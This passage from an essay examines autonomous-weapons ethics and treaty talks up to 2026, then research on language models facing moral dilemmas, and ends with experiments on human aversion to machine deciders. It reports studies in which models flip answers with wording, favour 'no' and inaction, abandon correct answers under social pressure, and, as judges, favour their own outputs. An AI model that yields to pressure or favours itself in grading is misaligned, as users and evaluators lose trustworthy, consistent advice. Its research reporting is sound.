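Armies do use numerical thresholds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold determined who had to make the decision but didn't define how many deaths would be excessive. According to press reports that summer, commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them.

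Dichter's feelings came from a family history similar to Yaalon's but led him to favour the bomb, so Yaalon's restraint doesn't prove that human feeling protects civilians. Their emotions made both men take the decision seriously but didn't show which of them was right.

### Can moral judgement be written as rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that weapons like these would face moral problems even if engineers perfected them. One of their objections begins with how programmers build machines. The blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets it out in three steps:

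1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement, meaning write it out as a complete list of rules.
2. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues take the claim about codifying from philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that following any moral code mechanically, however carefully it was drawn up, would seem wrong in some cases. The 2003 decision is a plausible example. Brody uses it to argue that no ranking of values holds in every situation, so no algorithm can be relied on to always give the right answer. MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks law and morality are already structured like automatic machines, and that people should automate making and enforcing law as far as possible.

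The objection is weaker than it looks, because a machine doesn't need a complete list of rules. As *Philosophical Disquisitions* points out, it can learn from examples, such as experts' verdicts on past strikes. Children learn to recognise cruelty in roughly the same way, before they can define it.

Learning has drawbacks in this setting, though. The experts have to agree on the verdicts, and if they disagree as Yaalon and Dichter did, the system will learn a compromise or whichever view is more common in the data. Enemies also change their tactics, so the next case may be unlike the earlier ones. A lawyer could read and challenge the prohibitions in Arkin's governor, but not whatever a learned system had picked up.

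Another reply is that a weapon need not handle every moral question. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argues that it's enough for a conscientious commander to use such weapons only where the weapons can recognise sufficient conditions for permissible killing. A submarine hunter in the open ocean, for instance, would rarely encounter civilians. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, argues that their use against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he grants that the usual criticisms don't rule out limited roles against particular kinds of target.

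A machine with no moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes overall than a human soldier. Purves and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, weighing them wrongly, and carrying out a sound decision badly. A machine might make far fewer mistakes of fact, such as taking a camera for a gun, and of execution, such as firing a second too late. *Philosophical Disquisitions* imagines a soldier with good moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with none that does so 5 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to argue that the people in the line of fire should prefer the soldier.

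That comparison assumes that the army attacks equally often either way. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. But if machines are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, commanders may use them more. In 5,000 attacks, the machine would hit 250 wrong targets, more than the soldier's 200. The machine's lower error rate protects civilians only if the number of attacks increases less than fourfold.

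### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target:

1. It counts against a killing in war if whoever decides on it does not act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to see something as a reason.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So there is a serious objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, however accurate it is.

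Purves and colleagues support this with the example of a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of an ethnicity he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but most people would still not want him in the army. Purves and colleagues accept that this objection could be outweighed if machines did much better than soldiers.

The example is less decisive than it seems. In real life, a racist soldier is dangerous because he may break the rules when nobody is watching. In the example, he is certain not to, but part of people's unease may remain anyway, as Greene says of the footbridge case.

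A more direct reply is that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act well, and that a concern with motives favours soldiers only if they are ideal. The objection also has an odd consequence, which Purves and colleagues accept. It counts against a landmine that can distinguish soldiers from children, because that mine selects its targets, but not against an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. They add that the smarter mine could still be better overall.

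The objection also needs a reason why the motive should matter to the person who dies. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the original argument "cuts both ways" and try to supply one. People normally have a right not to be killed, but soldiers on both sides, they argue, can be thought of as giving up part of this right to one another, so an enemy soldier who shoots them does them no wrong. They give it up only to someone who can understand what taking a life means. A machine has no life of its own to value, so it can't receive that permission, and an officer who sends one to kill wrongs the soldiers it kills. The capacity to act for moral reasons is what counts, and a submarine officer who launches a missile at people he'll never see still has it, even if he doesn't use it. A related argument in The Strategy Bridge's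 *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* is that a machine can't put itself in the position of the person it judges.

Unlike the earlier argument, this one explains the difference between a machine and a distant human. But no soldier signs such an agreement, and Skerker and colleagues leave aside conscripts, who did not choose to fight. If the agreement models what reasonable soldiers would accept, its terms should depend on what they would want. A soldier who might have to surrender could well prefer an enemy machine that always recognises a white flag to a human enemy whose friend has just been killed.

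Motives matter more clearly to people who are spared. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was lying in wait near an enemy trench when a half-dressed man jumped out and ran along the top, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a legitimate target, but Orwell saw him as a fellow creature rather than a Fascist and could not bring himself to shoot. Under similar orders, Arkin's governor would have been required to attack, and no rule would have prohibited it. No programmer would think to write an exception for a man holding up his trousers, and if a learning system picked up such restraint from examples, its commanders would probably treat it as a fault and correct it.

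The reasons a soldier responds to can therefore save someone the rules leave unprotected, but the Iraq survey suggests they can also get someone killed whom the rules protect. The survey asked about abuses but not acts of mercy, so it can't show which happens more often.

### What governments have agreed by late 2026

Governments disagree about how much human judgement to require and when. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before use. Britain's 2022 defence policy on artificial intelligence requires human involvement suited to the context, but allows this to consist of setting a weapon's limits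 in advance. Both positions are close to Burri's, since they allow the moral judgement to come before the machine picks a target. In a 2018 position paper, China defined the weapons it wanted to restrict so narrowly that the definition covers only those that can't be stopped once started, which few armies would want.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

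The following month, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. This treaty has 128 members and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on limits on killing without human control. But members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from arms producers including the United States and Russia weakened the result. On 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general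 had wanted one by the end of 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles. States could adopt the treaty without first deciding whether morality can be codified or whether soldiers have a right to a human enemy, because the ban would cover the weapons that raise those questions most sharply. They would still have to decide how many civilian deaths are excessive, since an attack on a bridge or a radar station can kill civilians too. The ban would also have a drawback if Arkin turned out to be right, because it would rule out anti-personnel machines that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

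## Language models answering moral dilemmas

The liver score, the bail algorithm and Arkin's ethical governor each do one job, but a language model will answer any dilemma someone can describe, and nobody has to agree on features or weights first. That makes it the easiest kind of algorithm to substitute for intuition, though it neither calculates outcomes nor has feelings to judge with.

When someone types in a dilemma, the model calculates a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Suppose it gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3. The software can choose the most likely piece every time, so the answer is always "no", or choose at random using those probabilities, so about three in ten answers are "yes".

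Training sets these probabilities in two stages. Developers first pretrain the model on human writing, then fine-tune it to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. The 0.7 therefore reflects what people have written about similar cases and which answers raters preferred. It does not come from adding up lives or from recoiling at the thought of pushing a stranger. Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include arithmetic, but they generate it the same way, one piece at a time.

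People who favor using algorithms for moral decisions expect them to treat similar cases alike and ignore morally irrelevant details. A language model might do neither, so researchers have to test it.

### Answering "no" both ways

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran four tests in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as one about assisted suicide, required a choice between following a moral rule and achieving a better overall outcome. The other nine were choices between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

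In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction even more strongly than people did. Some omission bias is defensible if, as Ross thought, the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Ross's view doesn't support inaction when acting would be harmless.

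In the other nine dilemmas, the models were also more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant changing nothing, according to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

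The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" to a dilemma even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. People barely have this bias. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version of the question asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Anyone who answers "no" to both has decided to stay and also to leave. A user could therefore reverse the models' advice by rewording the question.

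It is easy to confuse this with omission bias, since "no" often means doing nothing. To separate the two, researchers need cases in which helping requires action and others in which it doesn't, each worded both ways. With invented figures for how often a model chooses to help, the results might look like this:

| | "Yes" means helping | "No" means helping |
|---|---|---|
| You are in the meeting, so helping means leaving | "Do you leave to help?" 30% | "Do you stay in the meeting?" 50% |
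| You are with your roommate, so helping means staying | "Do you stay to help?" 60% | "Do you go to the meeting?" 80% |

This model helps 30 points more often when helping requires no action (omission bias) and 20 points more often when "no" is the helpful answer (yes–no bias). Only the yes–no bias is clearly a mistake, because the two questions in each row are about the same choice.

The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the models with 491 people. Both biases appeared again. 404 Media reports an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. A gap of 33.7 points means that the wording determines at least a third of a model's answers, by the method Demaree-Cotton applied to human judgements.

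Wording can affect people's answers too. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, describing the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved shifted people's answers by 50 percentage points. But the comparison with people shows that this particular rewording affects models more. That is still a serious fault in an adviser, because users have no reason to think the way they phrase the question matters.

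### How a chatbot learns to say no

In the last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, Meta had fine-tuned another as a chatbot, and researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the other two did not. Training on human writing alone therefore doesn't seem to produce these biases, and neither does every kind of fine-tuning. The evidence comes from one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues conclude only that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

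It is unclear why this would make models tend to answer "no". Perhaps raters like caution, since advice against taking a risk rarely looks foolish. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such problems. A rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would have contradicted it if the question had been phrased the opposite way.

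If fine-tuning is the cause, the finding is awkward for both sides of the dispute over intuition. A model trained on human writing may absorb some of the experience behind human feelings, as someone who shares Railton's view of emotion might hope, but fine-tuning can then alter its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. Someone who prefers calculation wants a person to choose the weights and defend them, but nobody chose to give weight to the word "no".

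### Separating the word from the verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested newer models on dilemmas from Cheung's study, mostly in July and August 2026. It covered five versions of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), three of GPT (5.4 mini, 5.5 and 5.6 Luna) and two of Gemini (3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite). These ten models were run with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million answers.

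A model's "no" may reflect a judgement against the act, but it may also reflect a bias toward the word "no" or toward whichever option is listed second. Huang therefore asked each question with "approve" and with "oppose", and listed "yes" first in some versions and "no" first in others. The basic score is how often the model picks the option with the better overall outcome when "yes" selects it, minus how often it does so when "no" selects it. A model that always gives opposite answers to the two questions scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores 0 − 1 = −1.

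With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the position:

"yes" printed first: −0.70 − 0.21 = −0.91

"no" printed first: −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49

The model favoured both "no" and whichever option came second, so these preferences reinforced each other when "no" was listed second and conflicted when it was listed first. These figures are not evidence that the model disapproved of the acts. But they cover less than half of the planned comparisons, because many of its answers did not fit the required format.

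Changing the order can't reveal everything, so Huang also replaced the words with letters, with A meaning "yes" in some questions and "no" in others. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test. With letters, it leaned towards whichever one meant "yes" by 0.42, so it tended to say "yes" both when asked whether it approved of a course of action and when asked whether it opposed it. This lean seems to depend on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang instead asked about two opposite courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, it shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero.

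Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. All 23 configurations showed at least one pull of this kind, and 20 still did under a stricter statistical test. More reasoning often helped. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of any sort at its maximum setting. But GPT-5.4 mini's score went from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little and 0.11 with a lot. Users also may not get the reasoning they ask for. On its low setting, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1 per cent of calls.

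Wording affected a model's answer most when the model was nearly undecided. People choosing between kidney patients were also most inconsistent in close cases, but repeating the question reveals this inconsistency. Repetition can miss a model's bias, because the bias shifts the answer in the same direction each time. When Huang had the models rate how acceptable each option was, about 90 per cent of the variation in a typical model's ratings came from changes in the form of the question and only about 10 per cent from repeating the same question. A hospital that tested a model by repeating identical questions would therefore greatly overestimate its consistency.

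A fairly simple remedy is to let the models answer in their own words. Huang asked them what they would do, then had two other models classify the replies. Of these replies, 97.5 per cent committed to one option. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of them and never assigned the same reply to opposite sides. The verdicts also matched the models' ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So the models have fairly stable leanings, which a demand for "yes" or "no" can distort.

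Two models can each answer consistently and still disagree completely. Huang placed each verdict on a scale from −1 (following the moral rule) to 1 (choosing the better overall outcome). On a dilemma based on events in Rwanda, the models averaged about −0.67, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.99. The model also defended the sacrifice in its written explanations, so it had not misread the scale. An organisation that chose one of these models for its price or speed would also be choosing a moral position, perhaps without knowing it.

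Reasoning does not seem to change that position much, at least in Opus 5. Greene links controlled reasoning to utilitarian answers in people, but Opus 5's position on Huang's scale moved by only 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning. The extra reasoning did make its answers less sensitive to the form of the question.

### Labels, bad smells and other people's opinions

A bail formula has no input for a smell, so a smell can't influence it. But a language model responds to anything in the text it receives, so its designers can't rely on leaving a feature out. In 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas that mentioned protected attributes and found significant biases in every model. A hospital could delete such details before giving the text to a model, but it would have to identify all of them and anything that might indirectly indicate them.

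The labels on the options can change a language model's answers to moral dilemmas. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models crash scenarios like those in the Moral Machine and reported whom each model preferred to spare. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this with LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small and now old model, and got nearly the same preferences. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed, because the model now chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer.

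A model's tendency to pick one label can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are unbalanced. Oh and Demberg found this imbalance in Takemoto's scenarios. Suppose the first option spares the young in 55% of cases. A model that always picks the first option will then seem to favour the young. With 50,000 scenarios, even a slight imbalance can make such an apparent preference statistically significant. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, several of the apparent preferences vanished.

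The model also sometimes replied that it could not choose, since people would die either way. Oh and Demberg considered this a good answer in principle, but a statistical analysis of preferences has to discard it. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* instead used a follow-up message telling ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet to pick an option. Discarding such answers and forcing a choice both make models look more decided than they are. The same problem arose when people could flip a coin to choose between kidney patients.

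Irrelevant stories can also shift a model's verdict. Some psychologists think that pleasant smells make people kinder and unpleasant noise makes them less kind, although others dispute the experiments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading about such things has a similar effect on language models. The study placed short passages before moral questions given to Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. The passages described pleasant things (such as a picnic), neutral things (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant things (such as a foul smell).

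Unpleasant passages generally made the models less likely to follow moral rules, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probability of following the rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Much of that fall was not due to unpleasantness, since neutral and pleasant passages also lowered the probability. In the easy cases, the largest gap between unpleasant and neutral passages in any model was a little over 10 points. The gap could be wider when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Qwen3-4B was over 15 points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1 was steadier than the three small models, with no significant shift in these judgements.

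In a hospital, people asking for advice often reveal their own opinion. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when told that the right answer was favoured, and abandoned 32 per cent of their right answers when told that a wrong one was. On moral questions, both figures were about 37 per cent.

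Kim and Flanigan's conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad is too strong, because the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time before any pressure, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is little reason to expect it to yield more to pressure towards those answers than to pressure away from them. The results do show that some models give way easily. Misleading pressure made GPT-4o-mini abandon 68 per cent of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o. This weakens the case for using a model as a check on a tired surgeon, because if the surgeon mentions which patient the team prefers, the model may simply repeat that preference.

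Companies that build products on a model can also influence it through their instructions. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, models told to think in terms of duties become much more sceptical of arguments from consequences, while the opposite instruction has a weaker effect. A patient who gets advice from such a product may never see its instructions.

### Can models find the considerations that matter?

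The evidence on moral reasoning is more favourable. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Describing such a result to Dolan, Maier said people rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist's. This finding is compatible with everything Cheung and colleagues reported, because readers can judge whether advice is thoughtful but can't tell from a single reply whether it would change if the dilemma were reworded.

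MoReBench, a benchmark that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, examines the reasoning itself. According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas. Each of the 500 public dilemmas has 10 to 30 criteria with different weights. One criterion might be whether the response identifies everyone the decision affects. The model writes an analysis, and another model judges, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion. In a simplified version of the scoring, an analysis that meets criteria worth 14 out of 20 points scores 70 per cent.

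A model can score well on MoReBench whichever option it chooses, but leading models captured only about 60 to 75 per cent of what the philosophers had listed. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that scores had almost no correlation with performance on other difficult tests, which suggests that making models more capable in general would not raise them.

Zhu and Lazar think that these scores understate what models can do, because the models and the philosophers had different tasks. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything that matters. Someone writing an analysis picks out the main points and develops an argument, and may leave out a consideration they know perfectly well. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how much of the philosophers' content appeared in them:

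| Model | Its own rubric | Its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This bears directly on the argument from information, that calculation loses features nobody has managed to list. When given a dilemma, a language model can apparently list most of the considerations a philosopher would. Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained 5,748 considerations missing from the philosophers' rubrics, while the philosophers' rubrics contained 2,542 missing from the models'. A hospital ethics committee could use such a list to check for considerations it had missed.

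The small models' results make high scores weaker evidence of judgement. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, yet Shaw and colleagues made a version of the same model much less likely to follow moral rules by putting a short story before the question. A model can evidently identify the considerations that matter without responding to them consistently. The measure also rewards long lists, because it counts how many of the philosophers' points appear and does not penalise trivial additions.

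Zhu and Lazar distinguish four abilities: noticing the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending something that fits the result. Writing a rubric mainly requires the first two, but the answer to a high-stakes dilemma often depends on the weighing. It is easy to see that the older ventilator patient is more likely to survive and the younger one has more years to gain, but hard to decide which should count for more.

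Zhu and Lazar look for evidence of weighing in the philosophers' rubrics. They found that 44 per cent of the criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The models may well have deserved the higher scores, but a score that rises so much when someone rewrites the criteria can't be a precise measure of moral reasoning.

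### One model marking another

All of these scores also depend on the models that mark the responses. Zhu and Lazar, like MoReBench, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to decide whether a response contained a given point. Some automation is unavoidable because no philosopher could check hundreds of thousands of pairs of responses and points, but a marking model can mistake similar wording for the same idea. It may also share blind spots with the models it marks, since both were trained on much of the same text.

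A model may also favour its own work. GPT-5.4 was one of the judges when Zhu and Lazar counted the considerations that appeared on only one side, and its own rubrics scored best, with 4.44 unique considerations for every one that only the philosophers had listed. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, had 2.88. GPT-5.4's rubrics may have been the richest. To guard against errors, Zhu and Lazar counted a point only if a separate comparison of the wording agreed with GPT-5.4, but this checked whether the point was new and gave little evidence of whether it was worth making.

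Huang's classifiers had a much easier job than models that mark moral analyses. They could decide whether "I would pull him back into the boat" means saving the man without making a moral judgement, and Huang could test them by changing the order of the options and comparing two families of models. Whether an analysis has taken a patient's autonomy seriously is partly a moral question. If two models agree about that, they may both be right or may have learned the same mistake. Researchers could find out by having several philosophers mark a sample without seeing the models' marks, which would also show how far the philosophers agree.

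### Moral performance and moral competence

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving good answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them good. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary of the argument, existing tests often show performance at most, and have not established the competence that would justify greater confidence in a model.

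How a model reaches its verdicts matters even to someone who cares only about results, because it affects how the model will handle new cases. A model that favours one kidney patient because that patient has waited longer should also give sensible verdicts on similar patients. But if it favours that patient because of a phrase common in its training text, its past verdicts are little evidence of how well it will judge the next case.

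Changing one detail of a dilemma at a time can test whether a model's stated reason is the basis for its verdict. Suppose a model gives the only ventilator to the older of two patients and explains that he is more likely to survive. Changing the patients' names, or the order in which they appear, should not change the verdict. Cutting his chance of survival from 80 to 10 per cent should change it, if survival was the reason. A model needs to pass both kinds of test on the same case, because one that always picks the older patient would pass every test of irrelevant changes without understanding the dilemma, and one that reacts to every change would pass many tests of relevant ones.

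The cases should also be new. Philosophers have written so much about trolleys that a model can repeat the usual verdict on the footbridge case without weighing anything, and Huang admits that some of the study's dilemmas were probably in the models' training data. A better test would keep the familiar wording but change a decisive fact. If the figure on the footbridge is a shop-window dummy, nobody should hesitate to push it, and a model that refuses because killing is wrong has responded to the familiar story and overlooked the change.

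Human judges would also fail some of these tests. Philosophers' verdicts changed with the order of the cases, and the judges in the war crimes experiment gave written reasons that left out the sympathy that had apparently affected them. It would therefore be unfair to require perfect consistency from a model. But people's failures are familiar enough that courts and hospitals have built appeals and second opinions around them. A model's sensitivity to the word "no" or the letter B is stranger, and every copy of the model has it, so checking the answer with a second copy won't help.

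### Which biases should a model lose?

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) argues that training the biases out of a model need not improve its decisions. People rely on mental shortcuts because these often work, and a shortcut that looks irrational in a laboratory may do well in ordinary life. Developers can reduce some social biases by balancing the training data, but cognitive biases pervade language. No text has a neutral version with all of them removed, so somebody has to decide which ones a model should keep. The article considers judging each bias by how well it works in the real world.

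That standard works when the outcome can be checked, such as whether a released defendant appears in court. It is much harder to apply to the footbridge dilemma or to deciding who gets a ventilator, because people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about which biases performed well.

Developers can remove the yes–no effect without taking sides, because no moral theory says that a choice becomes worse when someone asks about it the other way round. Omission bias is harder to remove neutrally, because a model without it would treat pushing the stranger as no worse than letting the five die, which a utilitarian would welcome and Ross would call a serious mistake. Developers could try to remove only the reluctance to act when acting harms nobody, which Ross's view doesn't support. They would then need to decide what counts as harm, and their decision would shape the advice of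 every copy of the model.

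## Experiments on how people judge machine and human deciders

Many people don't want a machine to settle moral questions, even when they find no fault with its answers. Psychologists study this reluctance by describing the same decision to different groups and changing only whether a person or a machine makes it. In most of these experiments, people approve less of the machine. It is less clear what a hospital or court should conclude from this, because people may have good or bad reasons for disapproving.

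### Blame for a robot that does nothing

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a runaway train in a mine that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards a single miner. Some participants read that a repairman had to decide, and others that a repair robot did. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to divert the train. They blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. When the decider did nothing, they blamed the robot more than the repairman.

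A year later, Malle's team found the difference again when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when the robot looked human.

Later work gives more support to the expectation than to the pattern of blame. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expected more utilitarian advice from an AI system than from a human. However, people also put more blame on anyone who followed utilitarian advice, and this extra blame did not depend on whether the advice came from a human or an AI system. Myers and Everett also describe a 2019 study by Young and Monroe, in which people put more trust in a decider who made the sacrifice than in one who didn't, by a similar margin for a self-driving car and a human. Neither study measured blame for the machine itself, so Malle's result may still be right for the case he tested.

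If this finding also holds for cars, manufacturers can't escape blame by programming a car to brake and stay in its lane. People may blame the car for not swerving more than they would blame a driver.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

The broadest evidence of aversion comes from Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), which reports nine studies with American and Canadian participants. They asked participants how far they agreed that it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. They reversed the score for the last item and averaged all three to get an approval score from 1 to 5.

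| Decision | Outcome | Approval of human | Approval of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike | Average of a good and a bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers fully | 3.43 | 2.71 |

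In the surgery case, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate.

A good outcome raised approval of both humans and machines but didn't remove the difference between them. HealthComp scored 2.71 when Jason recovered, slightly less than Dr Jones scored when Jason died. The scores come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions, so the comparison is rough. In the drone study that included both outcomes, people's preference for the human officer was about as strong after a successful strike as after a failed one.

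Bigman and Gray go a little too far in concluding that people are averse to machines for reasons beyond expecting worse results. An operation with a 95 per cent chance of success will probably succeed whoever orders it, so Jason's recovery is very little evidence of how well HealthComp would decide in other cases. Participants were asked whether the decider should make such decisions at all, and someone who thought HealthComp had been lucky could reasonably give it a low score.

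### Thinking and feeling

Participants also rated the decider's ability to think, plan and communicate, which Bigman and Gray call agency, and its ability to feel things such as pain, fear and happiness, which they call experience. In the parole study, a computer called CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. For experience, it scored 1.20, compared with the committee's 3.70.

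The researchers then estimated how much of the approval gap these ratings could account for. Approval was about 1.6 points higher for the committee. Among people who rated the two minds alike, the estimated gap was about 0.64 points, so perceived differences in mind accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the 1.6-point gap. In the surgery studies, no reliable gap remained. Both kinds of mental ability usually contributed, but when Jason recovered, only agency clearly did.

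This is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because people in the surgery and drone studies rated the decider's mind after judging whether it should decide. They may have disliked the idea of a machine deciding and then found a reason for their dislike, as Haidt's account of moral judgement predicts.

In another experiment, Bigman and Gray addressed this problem by varying the mind of a human. They described an officer, Colonel Jones, as high or low in the ability to think and high or low in the ability to feel. Approval of him making a decision about a drone strike rose by about half a point for each high ability. People therefore seem to want both abilities in anyone who makes such decisions, even when the alternative isn't a machine.

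The parole study also has a confound. Its committee consisted of legal and mental health experts and "representatives of the community", while CompNet was a supercomputer that government agencies used for calculations. The description of parole mentioned remorse and the victims' emotional testimony. Some people may have preferred the committee because it represented the public, or because the task seemed to call for sympathy.

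None of the nine studies included a decision without moral stakes for comparison, so the aversion may not be specific to morality. Participants also judged decisions about strangers, whereas a parent whose own child needed the operation might care more about the surgeon's compassion, or more about the success rate.

### Three attempts to raise acceptance

Bigman and Gray first tried limiting the machine to advice. They asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Most of them, 64, wanted Dr Jones to decide after a recommendation from HealthComp, while 32 chose Dr Jones alone and four chose HealthComp.

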